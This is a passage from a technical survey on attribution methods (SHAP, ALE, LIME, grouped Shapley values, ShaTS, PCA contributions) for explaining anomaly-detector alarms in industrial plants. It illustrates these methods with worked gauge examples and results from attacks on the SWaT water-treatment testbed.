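$$\tilde{f}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{bin } k} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j})\bigr]$$

where $k(x)$ is the bin that contains $x$ and $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for the other inputs in row $i$. Step 4 subtracts the mean of $\tilde{f}_j$ over all $n$ rows.

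Suppose one bin for gauge 1 runs from 3 to 5 and contains three rows of normal data, in which gauge 2 reads 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. Moving gauge 1 from 3 to 5 changes the score by 0.8 in the first row, 0 in the second and −0.8 in the third, so the average change is 0. If the gauges agree on average in every bin, the curve is flat. Real gauges are a little noisy, so their curves are only nearly flat. For two normally distributed gauges with a correlation of 0.99, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, the curve's height at a reading of 4 is 0.15.

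The score depends only on the two gauges, but an engineer who looked at this plot might conclude that gauge 1 has no effect on it. The effects cancel because moving gauge 1 closes the gap in some rows and widens it in others. Apley cautions against reading single-input curves on their own when inputs interact strongly, and defines an ALE surface for pairs of inputs that would reveal the dependence. With 51 channels, however, there are 1,275 pairs to look at.

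ALE needs to be adapted to explain a single alarm. According to Communications of the ACM, one research team ran SHAP, LIME, ALE and a gradient method each time its detectors flagged an anomaly in a test plant. One possible adaptation uses the height of the ALE curve at the gauge's current reading, which is about zero for gauge 1. Another uses the local difference in the score, with the other devices held at their readings during the alarm. With gauge 2 at 1, moving gauge 1 from 3 to 5 raises the score from 4 to 16, or by 6 per unit, the same result as LIME. The first adaptation ignores the other devices' readings during the alarm, while the second gives up the averaging that distinguishes ALE from LIME.

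*Enabling Efficient and Flexible Interpretability of Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes* (Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues, 2024) tests AcME-AD, a method built to explain single alarms. AcME-AD moves one input through its observed range, holds the others at their values during the alarm, and records how the score changes. An operator can then see which change would bring the score back below the threshold. In the gauge example, either lowering gauge 1 to 1 or raising gauge 2 to 4 would do this. The same ambiguity appears in one of the paper's examples, a fault in the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process. Either lowering the separator temperature or changing the setting of a steam valve would have made the data look normal.

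### Raw errors, gradients and LEMNA

Ranking channels by raw error needs no explanation method, because detectors that predict each channel already calculate the errors. If two gauges read 1 and 4 and a network reconstructs both as their average of 2.5, each has a squared error of 2.25, so they tie in the ranking.

Gradient saliency uses the slope of the score with respect to each input, which a neural network can supply directly. Fung and colleagues multiply this slope by the input's value, which gives $4 \times 6 = 24$ for gauge 1 and $1 \times (-6) = -6$ for gauge 2. The result depends on where the scale starts. If both gauges measured from a point 100 units lower, they would read 104 and 101. The gap and the score would be the same, but the attributions would become 624 and −606. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the readings,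 then multiplying by each reading's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of 0, it gives 12 and −3, the same as SHAP.

LEMNA, designed for security applications, perturbs the input as LIME does but fits a mixture of linear models instead of a single one. It also pushes neighbouring inputs towards similar coefficients, which suits consecutive readings from one sensor.

All of these methods report one number per input. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that this overlooks how sensors and actuators in a water system work together. They perturb the data around an alarm with random noise and fit a factorisation machine, a model that has a weight for each input and another for each pair:

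$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

For the gauges, the joint term $-2x_1x_2$ would appear as a pair weight. An operator could see from it that the two gauges disagree, which is all that can be concluded from the readings. But to compare their method with others, Avdalović and colleagues add the pair weights back into a single score for each device, so the scores no longer show which pair was involved.

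### One set of readings, two possible faults

If the true level is 1, gauge 1 is reading too high, and if it is 4, gauge 2 is reading too low. In both cases the readings are (4, 1) and the score is 9, so every method above returns the same attributions. No method of dividing up the score can identify the faulty gauge without other information, such as a dipstick measurement or a record of how much water has flowed into the tank.

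SHAP nevertheless seems to give a clear answer, with 12 for gauge 1 and −3 for gauge 2. This comes from the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the same value $b$ for both gauges, the attributions are $12 - 3b$ and $3b - 3$:

| Baseline for both gauges | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 |

SHAP assigns the whole score to the faulty gauge if the baseline equals the true level, but an engineer who knew the true level could find the fault without SHAP.

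In practice, engineers usually average the results over many rows of normal data, called background data. If the gauges agree in those rows, the result depends only on the average level. If the tank is usually at about 1, SHAP gives gauge 1 the entire score because its reading is the unusual one. That's a sensible guess, but it's wrong if gauge 2 has frozen at its usual value while the tank has filled to 4.

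Zero is a particularly risky baseline because its meaning can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, the attribution for a man's gender is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, even though the model's predictions are the same. Similarly, the attribution for an open valve depends on whether open is coded as 0 or 1.

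The average of normal operation is an imperfect baseline. Fung and colleagues suggest that no single reference, or sample of references, represents an industrial plant's normal behaviour well, because a plant runs through many different states. For example, a tank that alternates between full and empty may average half full but is hardly ever at that level. Their overview lists SHAP among the methods that need no baseline, but SHAP's background data serve as one, so the choice of rows affects the result.

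### Readings that never occur together

Calculating the SHAP values required the detector's score for the pair (4, 0), in which the gauges disagree even more than they did during the alarm. That score, 16, is the largest number in the calculation. This does no harm when the detector is a known formula, but a trained network's training data probably contained no such pair, so its output there may be close to arbitrary. Many similar combinations are possible in a real plant, such as a running pump with no flow.

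Apley compared ALE with partial dependence, an older method that combines each value of one input with every observed value of the other. He fitted a decision tree to 200 generated data points in which the two inputs were almost equal, so many of these combinations lay far from any data. The partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values because the tree's output there was a poor guess. The ALE curves stayed close to the truth because ALE moves each row only within its own bin. In 50 repetitions with noisy data and neural networks, ALE was again close to the truth every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful.

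SHAP can have the same problem when it fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP takes the known inputs into account, but they suggest treating inputs as independent to make the calculation manageable. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common baselines: random values, values that fit the known inputs, and values that follow from causal relationships in the data. Using values that fit the known inputs would give each gauge 4.5, whatever the usual level, but engineers would need to know how the inputs depend on each other. They typically don't know this and have to approximate it, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

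### Total error or the worst channel

The gauge example has only one output to explain. A detector that predicts 51 channels has 51 errors, and an attribution method can explain any one of them or their average. *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems* (Oswal, Shinde and Murli, 2025) uses Kernel SHAP to find which inputs contributed to an autoencoder's reconstruction error on data from SWaT, the Singapore water plant. Each window contains 12 readings from each of 51 channels, for a total of 612 inputs.

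The standard software for SHAP, LIME and LEMNA expects a model with a single output, so Fung and colleagues use these methods to explain only the model's output for the channel with the largest prediction error. Their gradient methods instead explain the average error over all channels. This difference may partly explain why the methods sometimes disagree in their comparison.

In the earlier example of an attack on a water tank, the level sensor accounted for about three quarters of the total error and the pump for most of the rest. Explaining only the channel with the largest error, the level sensor, would leave out the pump's unexpected behaviour.

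A deeper problem with explaining a forecast is that the explanation doesn't depend on the actual reading $y$. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same attributions for the deviation $f(x) - y$ as for the forecast $f(x)$. Suppose a network forecasts a level as $2u + w$ from two earlier readings, $u = 3$ and $w = 1$. The forecast is 7, and with a baseline of 0, $u$ contributes 6 and $w$ contributes 1. These contributions are the same whether the gauge then reads 7, which is normal, or 2, which is not, so they explain the forecast but contain no information about what went wrong.

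Squaring the error, as most detectors do, doesn't help much. If the gauge reads 2, the attributions for the squared error are 18 and 3, still a ratio of six to one. The false value may well be the gauge's reading of 2, which isn't among the inputs and so can't receive any attribution until the window slides forward to include it.

Idé and Abe propose an alternative called likelihood compensation. It looks for the smallest changes to the inputs that would make the observed output plausible, and scores each input by the size of its change. These scores respond to the deviation, but they wouldn't show which gauge is wrong, because subtracting 3 from gauge 1 and adding 3 to gauge 2 close the gap equally well.

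### Sampling noise and computing time

Kernel SHAP, LIME and LEMNA all use random samples, so running one of them twice on the same alarm can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because it gives distant samples little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several important sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

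Sampling noise matters most when inputs have similar scores. If an attribution method produced a list like the one in Fung and colleagues' survey, where the last seven scores were almost equal, random variation of a few hundredths could reorder those seven but would leave the top three in place. Engineers can check for this by repeating the calculation with different random samples. Using more samples reduces the noise but doesn't correct for a poorly chosen baseline, which distorts the scores in the same way on every run.

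More samples also take more time. Kernel SHAP has to run the detector for every sampled group of inputs combined with every row of background data, so 2,000 groups and 1,825 rows mean 3.65 million runs. Zaccaria and colleagues timed it on a desktop computer, using an isolation forest trained on Tennessee Eastman data with 52 features:

| Method | Share of training data used as background | Seconds per alarm |
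|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 5% | 30 |
| Kernel SHAP | 10% | 62 |
| Kernel SHAP | 20% | 124 |
| Kernel SHAP | 50% | 656 |
| AcME-AD | 100% | 3 |

An explanation that takes 656 seconds would use more than half of the 20 minutes an operator might have before a tank overflows. Using less background data is faster, but Zaccaria and colleagues warn that it can make explanations unreliable. AcME-AD's speed advantage was smaller on data from a packaging machine with 162 features and only 2,725 rows, where it took 19 seconds and Kernel SHAP took 16 to 66 seconds.

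LIME's running time depends mainly on the number of samples and the speed of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes for a prediction from a large image network. ALE runs the model twice per row for each input, regardless of the number of bins. For 52 inputs and 36,500 rows, that is 3.8 million runs, but engineers can do them once in advance instead of at every alarm. Gradient saliency takes a single backward pass through the network, and raw-error ranking takes no extra runs.

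### When the methods disagree

Fung and colleagues publish sample output from their software for one attack on SWaT, which shows where four methods rank the manipulated device among the plant's 51 channels. They calculated the ranks twice, once for a time window that begins when the attack does and once for the window that ends when the alarm sounds:

| Method | Rank, window from the start of the attack | Rank, window at the alarm |
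|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient saliency | 4 | 15 |
| LEMNA | 7 | 9 |
| SHAP | 10 | 15 |

When the alarm is raised, a list of the ten most suspect devices would include the manipulated one under raw-error ranking and LEMNA, but not under SHAP or gradient saliency. An operator's list can therefore depend heavily on which method the engineers installed. This example can't show which method is best, because it covers one attack on one network, and Fung and colleagues note that the ranks vary with randomness in training and attribution.

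Even versions of the same method can conflict. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten inputs. With a fixed baseline, the Shapley values of the seven unused inputs were zero, as they should be. A version that averaged over patients with matching values gave the unused inputs non-zero shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made this version give all ten inputs identical shares, because no two patients matched exactly any more. Sensor readings with several decimal places rarely match exactly either.

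Methods agreed more in other comparisons. Zaccaria and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP and AcME-AD produced very similar overall rankings on the Tennessee Eastman data, and Idé and Abe found that Shapley values and a version of integrated gradients averaged over many baselines consistently gave similar scores. But agreement is weak evidence that an attribution is right, because methods that use the same baseline also share the errors it causes. For example, with a baseline of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients both give gauge 1 a share of 12 and gauge 2 a share of −3, even when gauge 2 is the broken one.

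## From model inputs to physical devices

SHAP and similar methods return one number for each model input, and a single device can supply dozens of inputs. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested ShaTS, their attribution method for time series, on a detector that reads ten seconds of data at a time from SWaT, the Singapore water plant. They dropped seven devices whose readings never varied, which left 44. Of these, 25 report continuous values, such as a water level, and supply ten inputs each, one per second. The other 19 report states, such as on and off, and each state has its own yes-or-no input for every second. These 19 devices have 44 states in total, which would fit three for each of the six motorised valves and two for each of the other 13 devices. A single valve would then supply 30 inputs, out of 690 in total.

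An operator cannot act on a score for a single model input, such as the "closed" code of a valve four seconds ago. The inputs that belong to each device have to be grouped back together, and the result depends on when this is done.

### Adding up the pieces or grouping them first

The usual way to get a device's share is to calculate a share for each of its inputs and then add them up, as the turbofan system mentioned earlier does. The alternative is to treat each device as one player from the start, switching all its inputs together between their real values and their background values.

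Suppose that device A supplies two inputs and device B one, and that the anomaly score rises from 0 to 1 only when all three are abnormal. If the inputs switch to their real values one at a time, the last one to switch gets credit for the whole rise. Each input comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, which gives A two thirds and B one third. If A's two inputs switch together, each device comes last in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half.

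The gap grows with the number of inputs a device is split into. If a three-state valve and a level sensor trigger an alarm only when all 40 of their inputs are abnormal, adding up the input scores gives the valve three quarters of the total, while grouping the inputs by device before scoring still gives it half.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, set out the grouped calculation, and ShaTS uses the same formula. It is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of inputs, arranged here by the number $k$ of groups that have already switched:

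$$\phi_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|T|=k} \bigl[v(T \cup \{g\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, $T$ is a set of $k$ groups that excludes group $g$, and $v(T)$ is the average output when only the groups in $T$ have their real values.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent, but they note that these conditions rarely hold in practice. A plant violates independence because its control loops connect the devices. In their simulations with a linear model, correlation between groups made the results differ, but multiplying inputs from different groups did not on its own. This is expected, because both calculations split the effect of a pair in half when its two inputs come from different devices. With independent inputs, the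 results differ only if three or more inputs act together and the devices supply unequal numbers of them.

A model that outputs a probability can easily behave this way, because once a few inputs have pushed the probability close to 1, the others can add almost nothing. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example from credit scoring. The inputs are a customer's number of payments up to three months late ($x_1$), the number more than three months late ($x_2$) and income ($x_3$), and the model is

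$$f = \sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

With values of 0, 40 and 20 and a baseline of zero, either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone pushes the output almost to 1. Each gets half of the attribution and $x_1$ gets none, so the late payments account for half. A bank could equally well record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, which are both 40. The same model then becomes $\sigma(-10 + \tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2 + x_3)$, and any one of the three inputs is enough. Each gets a third, so the late payments now account for two thirds, although neither the customer nor the prediction has changed. Grouping the late-payment inputs before dividing the attribution gives them half in both cases.

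If an attribution method switches a valve's yes-or-no codes separately, the detector has to score valves that are open and closed at once, or in no state at all. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) calls the common practice of summing the attributions of such codes "generally not justified and false". In its numerical example, changing the coding changed even the sign of the attribution. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes the practice as a "common misconception".

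Grouping by device prevents impossible combinations within a device but not between devices. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to prevent those between devices too. They replace a sensor's entire record in the window with its record from normal windows in which the other sensors behaved similarly, and measure how far the score falls. They also replace single readings to find when the anomaly began, and write that these effects add up to the sensor's total. But they don't always, as the three-input example shows. Replacing either of A's inputs removes the whole rise of 1, so the two effects add up to 2, but replacing both also removes only 1.

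### Which answer suits an operator

The grouped answer is better for choosing a repair because a crew inspects or replaces a whole valve. The number of codes a programmer gave the valve doesn't affect whether it is broken, but under the summed calculation, recording its state in more detail can move it higher in the ranking of suspected devices.

Grouped attributions may also depend less on the choice of background data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) explained the same predictions with ten background sets. The results varied most for Kernel SHAP, which treated every reading as a separate player, and stayed similar for the paper's grouped method. None of the study's four datasets came from a process plant.

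However, a grouped score doesn't show which of a device's readings were unusual. The Owen value restores this detail. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, it first divides the output among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. In the three-input example, A gets a half, with a quarter for each of its inputs. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) points out that the members' Owen values always add up to the group's Shapley value, so the two levels are consistent. The standard SHAP software library can calculate Owen values.

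Someone has to define the groups. Kim and Park used an algorithm to group variables that are statistically dependent on each other. On data from an electricity transformer, this made the explanations more faithful to the model, in that masking the most important inputs damaged the predictions more than it did when every variable was its own group. But one of the groups combines oil temperature with a measure of electrical load, which does not correspond to a part that a technician can replace. Plants usually have a list of devices already, and the signal names may even show which stage each signal belongs to. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) assigned SWaT's signals to stages automatically, using the first digit of each device number.

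### Instants, devices and stages

For SWaT, grouping the readings by instant, device or process stage gives ShaTS 10, 44 or 6 groups.

Even with 44 groups, an exact calculation would need $2^{43}$ subsets for each device, or about 8.8 trillion. ShaTS instead estimates the average change for each size $k$ from a random sample $R_k$ of $m_k$ subsets:

$$\phi_g \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{m_k} \sum_{T \in R_k} \bigl[v(T \cup \{g\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

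This technique, called stratified sampling, ensures that every size contributes. The number $m_k$ grows in proportion to $(k+1)^{2/3}$, up to the number of subsets that exist. Franco de la Peña and colleagues set a budget of 20 subsets per group for each value, or 880 per device. Their formula assigns 4 of these to subsets containing one other device and 31 to subsets containing 42 of the other 43.

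Each stage has only 32 possible subsets, fewer than the stage-level budget of 120, so the formula includes them all. The stage scores therefore have no error from sampling subsets, although they still depend on the background data.

Grouping by instant helps show when an attack starts or ends. Nine of the attacks started or ended in the test data. As an attack began, the latest readings in the window contributed most, and as it ended, the earliest ones did. In the last window of one attack that the detector still flagged, only the oldest of the ten readings contributed significantly. Summed SHAP showed the change less clearly, but this comparison is based on heat maps, with no numerical score.

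Longer windows may need groups that span more than one second. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of dividing a record into segments, using data such as hand gestures and the brightness of stars. The number of segments mattered more than the method used to divide them, and segments of equal length did better than most of the more elaborate methods.

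### Keeping up with the plant

SWaT records new readings every second, so Franco de la Peña and colleagues set a limit of one second to explain a window. They tested ShaTS and Kernel SHAP on a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card, varying the number of subsets from 500 to 8,000 and the background data from 10 to 320 windows. ShaTS took less than a second in most of these settings and always fit in the card's memory. Kernel SHAP exceeded the time limit more often, frequently needed more memory than the card had, and couldn't run with the largest settings.

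Window length made a bigger difference. With a 60-second window, the detector has 4,140 inputs, and Kernel SHAP has to calculate a share for each before adding them up. ShaTS still calculates only 44 shares. Its running time hardly changed as the window grew from 2 to 60 seconds, while Kernel SHAP soon went over the limit.

A one-second limit is stricter than most operators need, because they usually need only one explanation, when the alarm sounds. Speed matters more for a display that updates continuously or during a flood of alarms.

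### Twenty-one attacks

The test data contained parts of 28 attacks on SWaT, and the detector caught 21. For each detected attack, Franco de la Peña and colleagues averaged every device's share over the attack and checked whether the attacker had manipulated the device with the highest average. They report that ShaTS ranked a manipulated device first in 14 attacks, and summed SHAP did so in 6. For process stages, the figures are 19 and 8.

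Their detailed results support the stage figures, but a strict count gives 13 and 5 for devices. The difference may come from one of two attacks that involved pump P-101, in which both methods ranked its backup, P-102, first. Another complication is that eight of the 21 attacks manipulated two or three devices at once, and finding any one of them counts as a success:

| Right answer, by strict count | ShaTS | Summed SHAP |
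|---|---|---|
| Device first, 13 attacks on one device | 10 | 3 |
| Device first, 8 attacks on several devices | 3 | 2 |
| Device first, all 21 attacks | 13 | 5 |
| At least one attacked device in the top three | 15 | 8 |
| Stage first, all 21 attacks | 19 | 8 |

ShaTS's lead is largest for attacks on one device, so the generous scoring doesn't explain it. ShaTS was also right in eight attacks where summed SHAP had the wrong device, and summed SHAP was never right where ShaTS was wrong. But a success in an attack on several devices is only a partial answer. In one such attack, ShaTS correctly ranked the pressure sensor DPIT-301 first, but an operator would still have had to find a valve and a pump.

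All three of ShaTS's failures on single devices involved valves. It could not have succeeded in one case, because valve MV-504 is not among the 44 devices whose data the detector receives. Staged attacks normally target recorded devices.

In 6 of the 21 attacks (29%), a list of the top three devices from ShaTS would have included none of the attacked devices. The seven practitioners in the earlier survey gave an average rating of 2.57 out of 5 to a list of five devices with a similar error rate.

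### Why the lead may be smaller in practice

The detector is a supervised classifier trained on labelled attacks, and it had probably seen most of the test attacks during training, an advantage few plants could give it. Franco de la Peña and colleagues cut the record into 1,000-second segments, tested on the last fifth of each, and trained the final model on the rest, leaving out 50-second gaps between the parts. A test stretch and its gaps last at most 300 seconds, so any tested attack longer than five minutes also appears in the training data. If the network had learned to recognise a particular false reading from LIT-301, that sensor would get a large share when the same reading appeared again. ShaTS could do worse on a fault new to the detector, and this experiment can't measure how much worse.

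The scores are also averages over all the tested windows of an attack, whereas an operator has only the first few when the alarm sounds. For both methods, they exclude the seven attacks that the detector missed. With those included, ShaTS identified an attacked device in 13 of 28 attacks, or 46%.

Some of ShaTS's lead over SHAP may come from more thorough sampling. ShaTS used up to 880 subsets for each device, while Kernel SHAP, on the software's automatic setting, used 3,428 for all 690 inputs, or about five per input. SHAP's scores were often nearly tied. In an attack on the sensor AIT-504, for example, SHAP gave 17.9% to another sensor and 17.8% to AIT-504, so a different random sample might have reversed the order. Summed SHAP also ranked the flow meter FIT-101 first in eight attacks, none of which targeted it, and sampling noise is a less likely explanation for that pattern.

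A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of detector runs, or use the SHAP library's grouped method. Franco de la Peña and colleagues leave other SHAP methods to future work. Kim and Park excluded ShaTS from their comparison because ShaTS needs groups defined by experts.

Both methods used the same 500 background windows, 12.1% of which contained attacks. The attributions therefore compare each window with a mixture of normal operation and attacks, although an operator would want to know how the window differs from normal operation alone. All the results come from one plant and cover attacks but not wear.

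### When only the stage is clear

One attack on the ultrafiltration stage targeted valve MV-303. ShaTS gave 40.7% of the attribution to a different valve, MV-301, and did not rank MV-303 among its top three devices. All three were in the ultrafiltration stage, however, and when ShaTS treated whole stages as players, it gave ultrafiltration 70.8%. Summed SHAP also ranked this stage first, with 39.4%, but the device it ranked highest was a pump in the plant's first stage.

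The ultrafiltration stage has eight of the 44 devices. If all eight are equally suspect and each check takes ten minutes, a crew needs 45 minutes on average to find the one responsible, compared with several hours when searching the whole plant. The operator may also be able to stop the flow into the stage before anyone knows which device to repair.

Looking at the stage would often have helped, because ShaTS identified the right stage in seven of the eight attacks where it ranked the wrong device first. Stages are easier to guess than devices, but random guesses would have been right in only four or five of the 21 attacks. By this standard, summed SHAP's result, eight correct stages, is weak.

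Deciding when to distrust the device ranking is harder. One possible rule is to report only the stage unless the top device has more than half of the total score. Eight attacks met this condition, and the top device was correct in six of them, compared with 7 of the other 13. In the two mistakes, ShaTS gave the backup pump P-102 88.0% and 91.6% of the score, among the highest shares in the whole test, although the attacker had manipulated P-101. The stage was correct both times, so it seems safer to always show operators the stage, along with the devices in it.

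Other systems for SWaT also work at the stage level. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) scores the six stages, then looks within the stage it flags for sensors and actuators that are no longer consistent with each other. *Data Driven Diagnosis* aims to trace abnormal signals to the stage where they began. In 8 of 11 cases, its list of possible stages included at least one that had been under attack, but it relies on causal assumptions about the plant that the researchers couldn't fully check.

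A stage score can reveal a problem that does not show in the faulty device's own score. *DARTs* (2025) describes an attack on the sensor AIT-504 in which its anomaly score stayed fairly stable while the scores of related sensors rose. The anomaly spread to nine other channels, all in the same stage as AIT-504.

An explanation can also identify the right device but the wrong stage. In an attack on P-101 in the first stage, ShaTS correctly ranked the pump first among devices, with a score of only 9.1%, but gave the fourth stage 41.2%. An operator who trusted the stage score would have searched the wrong part of the plant. ShaTS calculates device and stage scores separately, so a stage's score may not equal the sum of its devices' scores. The SHAP library supports groups within groups, as *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains, so readings could be grouped by device and devices by stage. The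 scores would then add up, and the operator could see whether a stage's high score came from one device or from small contributions by many.

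## Why the top-ranked sensor is often not the cause

Grouping a detector's inputs by device gives the operator a ranked list of sensors and actuators, but the device at the top is often working correctly. A fault in one device can raise the scores of healthy ones in two ways. The detector combines readings from related sensors in its calculations, and the plant's controllers respond to a false reading by adjusting healthy valves and pumps.

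### How errors spread inside the model

Suppose three gauges measure the level of one tank. Principal component analysis (PCA), a long-established method for monitoring process plants, models how the readings normally vary together. It then compares each new set of readings with the nearest set that fits this pattern. Because the gauges normally agree, that set assigns each gauge the average of the three readings. If the true level is 0 and the first gauge reads 3 while the other two correctly read 0, the average is 1 and the differences are 2, −1 and −1. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, so the two healthy gauges account for a third of the total.

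Engineers call this smearing. The contribution plot, the traditional chart for tracing a PCA alarm, shows each sensor's squared error as a bar, so looking for the tallest bar is the same as ranking sensors by raw error. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, explain that PCA compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then expands them again, so each reading can affect the reconstruction of every other. The effect tends to be stronger between closely correlated sensors, and it depends on how many numbers the engineer keeps. Autoencoders also compress and expand their inputs, so their errors can smear too.

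A forecasting network uses only earlier readings. In the first second of a fault, the false reading isn't yet an input, so the extra error appears only on the faulty channel. From the next second on, the false reading is an input and can distort the forecasts for all the other channels.

The faulty gauge in the example at least has the largest error, but that isn't always so. Suppose that three sensors normally keep the proportion 6 : 3 : 2, and that the first one reads 7 when all three should read 0 (the numbers are invented):

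| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest normal combination | 5.14 | 2.57 | 1.71 |
| Squared error | 3.45 | 6.61 | 2.94 |
| Reconstruction-based contribution | 13.0 | 8.1 | 3.2 |

Sensor 1 normally varies most, so the nearest normal combination of readings is fairly close to its false reading but well above the true values of the other two. An operator following a contribution plot would send a crew to sensor 2.

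The last row of the table comes from a method that Alcala and Qin (2008) propose in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*. For each sensor in turn, it finds the correction to that sensor alone that would reduce the total error most, and uses the size of the reduction as the score. For squared errors this comes to

$$\text{RBC}_i = \frac{(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the fraction of a fault in sensor $i$ that remains as an error on sensor $i$ itself. With the three gauges, a fault of 3 left an error of 2, so $c_i$ is 2/3 for each gauge and the scores are 6, 1.5 and 1.5. Lowering gauge 1 by 3 makes all the gauges agree and removes the whole error of 6. The best correction to gauge 2 moves it to 1.5, halfway between the other two, which still leaves an error of 4.5.

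These scores are proportional to the squared errors, so for three identical gauges the method doesn't improve on a contribution plot. It helps when $c_i$ differs between sensors, as in the table, where it correctly ranks sensor 1 first.

Alcala and Qin prove that if a single sensor is faulty, and the fault is large enough to make normal variation negligible, no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one. Contribution plots don't guarantee this. But a healthy sensor can still tie with the faulty one. If only one relationship connects the sensors, correcting any of them restores it, so they all get the same score. Two gauges on one tank tie for this reason, and a third gauge is needed to break the tie.

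With smaller faults, random variation also affects the ranking. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults of random size in a system of six sensors. Among the faults that the squared error detected, contribution plots ranked the faulty sensor first in 78.3% of cases and reconstruction-based contributions in 90.9%. Switching to an alarm score that also counts how extreme the readings are within the normal pattern helped even more, raising the figures to 95.3% and 97.9%. Researchers still work with the method, for example on aircraft sensors in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) and on industrial processes in *Root-KGD* (2024).

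Shapley values can also correct the order. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) calculates them by filling in the missing readings with values that fit the known ones. For the 6 : 3 : 2 sensors this gives 6.8, 4.3 and 1.9 if normal readings contain almost no noise, so the faulty sensor again comes first. Takeishi tested the method on the specifications of 387 cars, replacing one feature of one car at a time with an extreme value. In one trial the altered feature was the car's weight, but the largest raw error was on engine size. The Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than the raw errors did. Changing one of a car's specifications in the data doesn't change the others, so this test covers smearing in the model but not side effects in a plant.

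The guarantee for reconstruction-based contributions also does not hold when several sensors fail together. In simulations by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues with two faulty sensors out of six, contribution plots of the squared error were right in at most 7% of cases. Checking how far each sensor's reading was from that sensor's average worked better than any of the three contribution methods they tested. They therefore advise engineers to use all the variables together to detect a fault, then examine each variable separately, unless the PCA components have a clear physical meaning.

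That advice depends on healthy sensors continuing to read normally, as they did in the simulations, where the researchers added an error only to the faulty sensors. In a plant with control loops, the other readings change too.

### How trouble spreads through the plant

A better formula can reduce smearing, which is a flaw in the reconstruction, but it can't remove the effects of a controller's response, because the other devices really are behaving abnormally.

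Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, describe an attack on SWaT that opened the inlet valve MV-101 while the first tank was already full. Their neural network flagged the valve, but also the flow meter FIT-101, the level sensor LIT-101 and the pump P-101. Both sensors were reading correctly, because water was flowing into a full tank and the level was too high. The researchers acknowledge that their method lists every affected device "without distinguishing the original cause from its consequences", although they think even an approximate location is valuable to an operator.

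They also argue that stored readings generally can't reveal the original cause. A controller reads its inputs and updates its outputs within milliseconds, but SWaT records only one entry per second. The same entry can therefore contain both a false reading and the controller's response to it, without showing which came first. This is less of a problem for slow effects, such as a tank level that takes minutes to change.

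Sometimes the side effects set off the alarm. In an attack that Fung and colleagues examine, the attacker raised the reading of AIT-504, a chemical sensor, to 16, which shut down the reverse osmosis stage. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the detector. As the plant responded and other readings drifted, the total error grew until the alarm sounded, more than 100 seconds after the attack began. By then, many healthy devices also looked abnormal.

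### A test on 156 manipulations

In a 2024 comparison, Fung and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked sensor is not the cause of an anomaly. They trained five detectors. Three are neural networks that forecast all the channels together: a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, which carry a memory from one reading to the next. The other two treat each channel separately. The autoregressive model (AR) uses a linear formula to forecast a reading from the previous ten, and PASAD measures how far a channel's recent signal has moved from its usual pattern.

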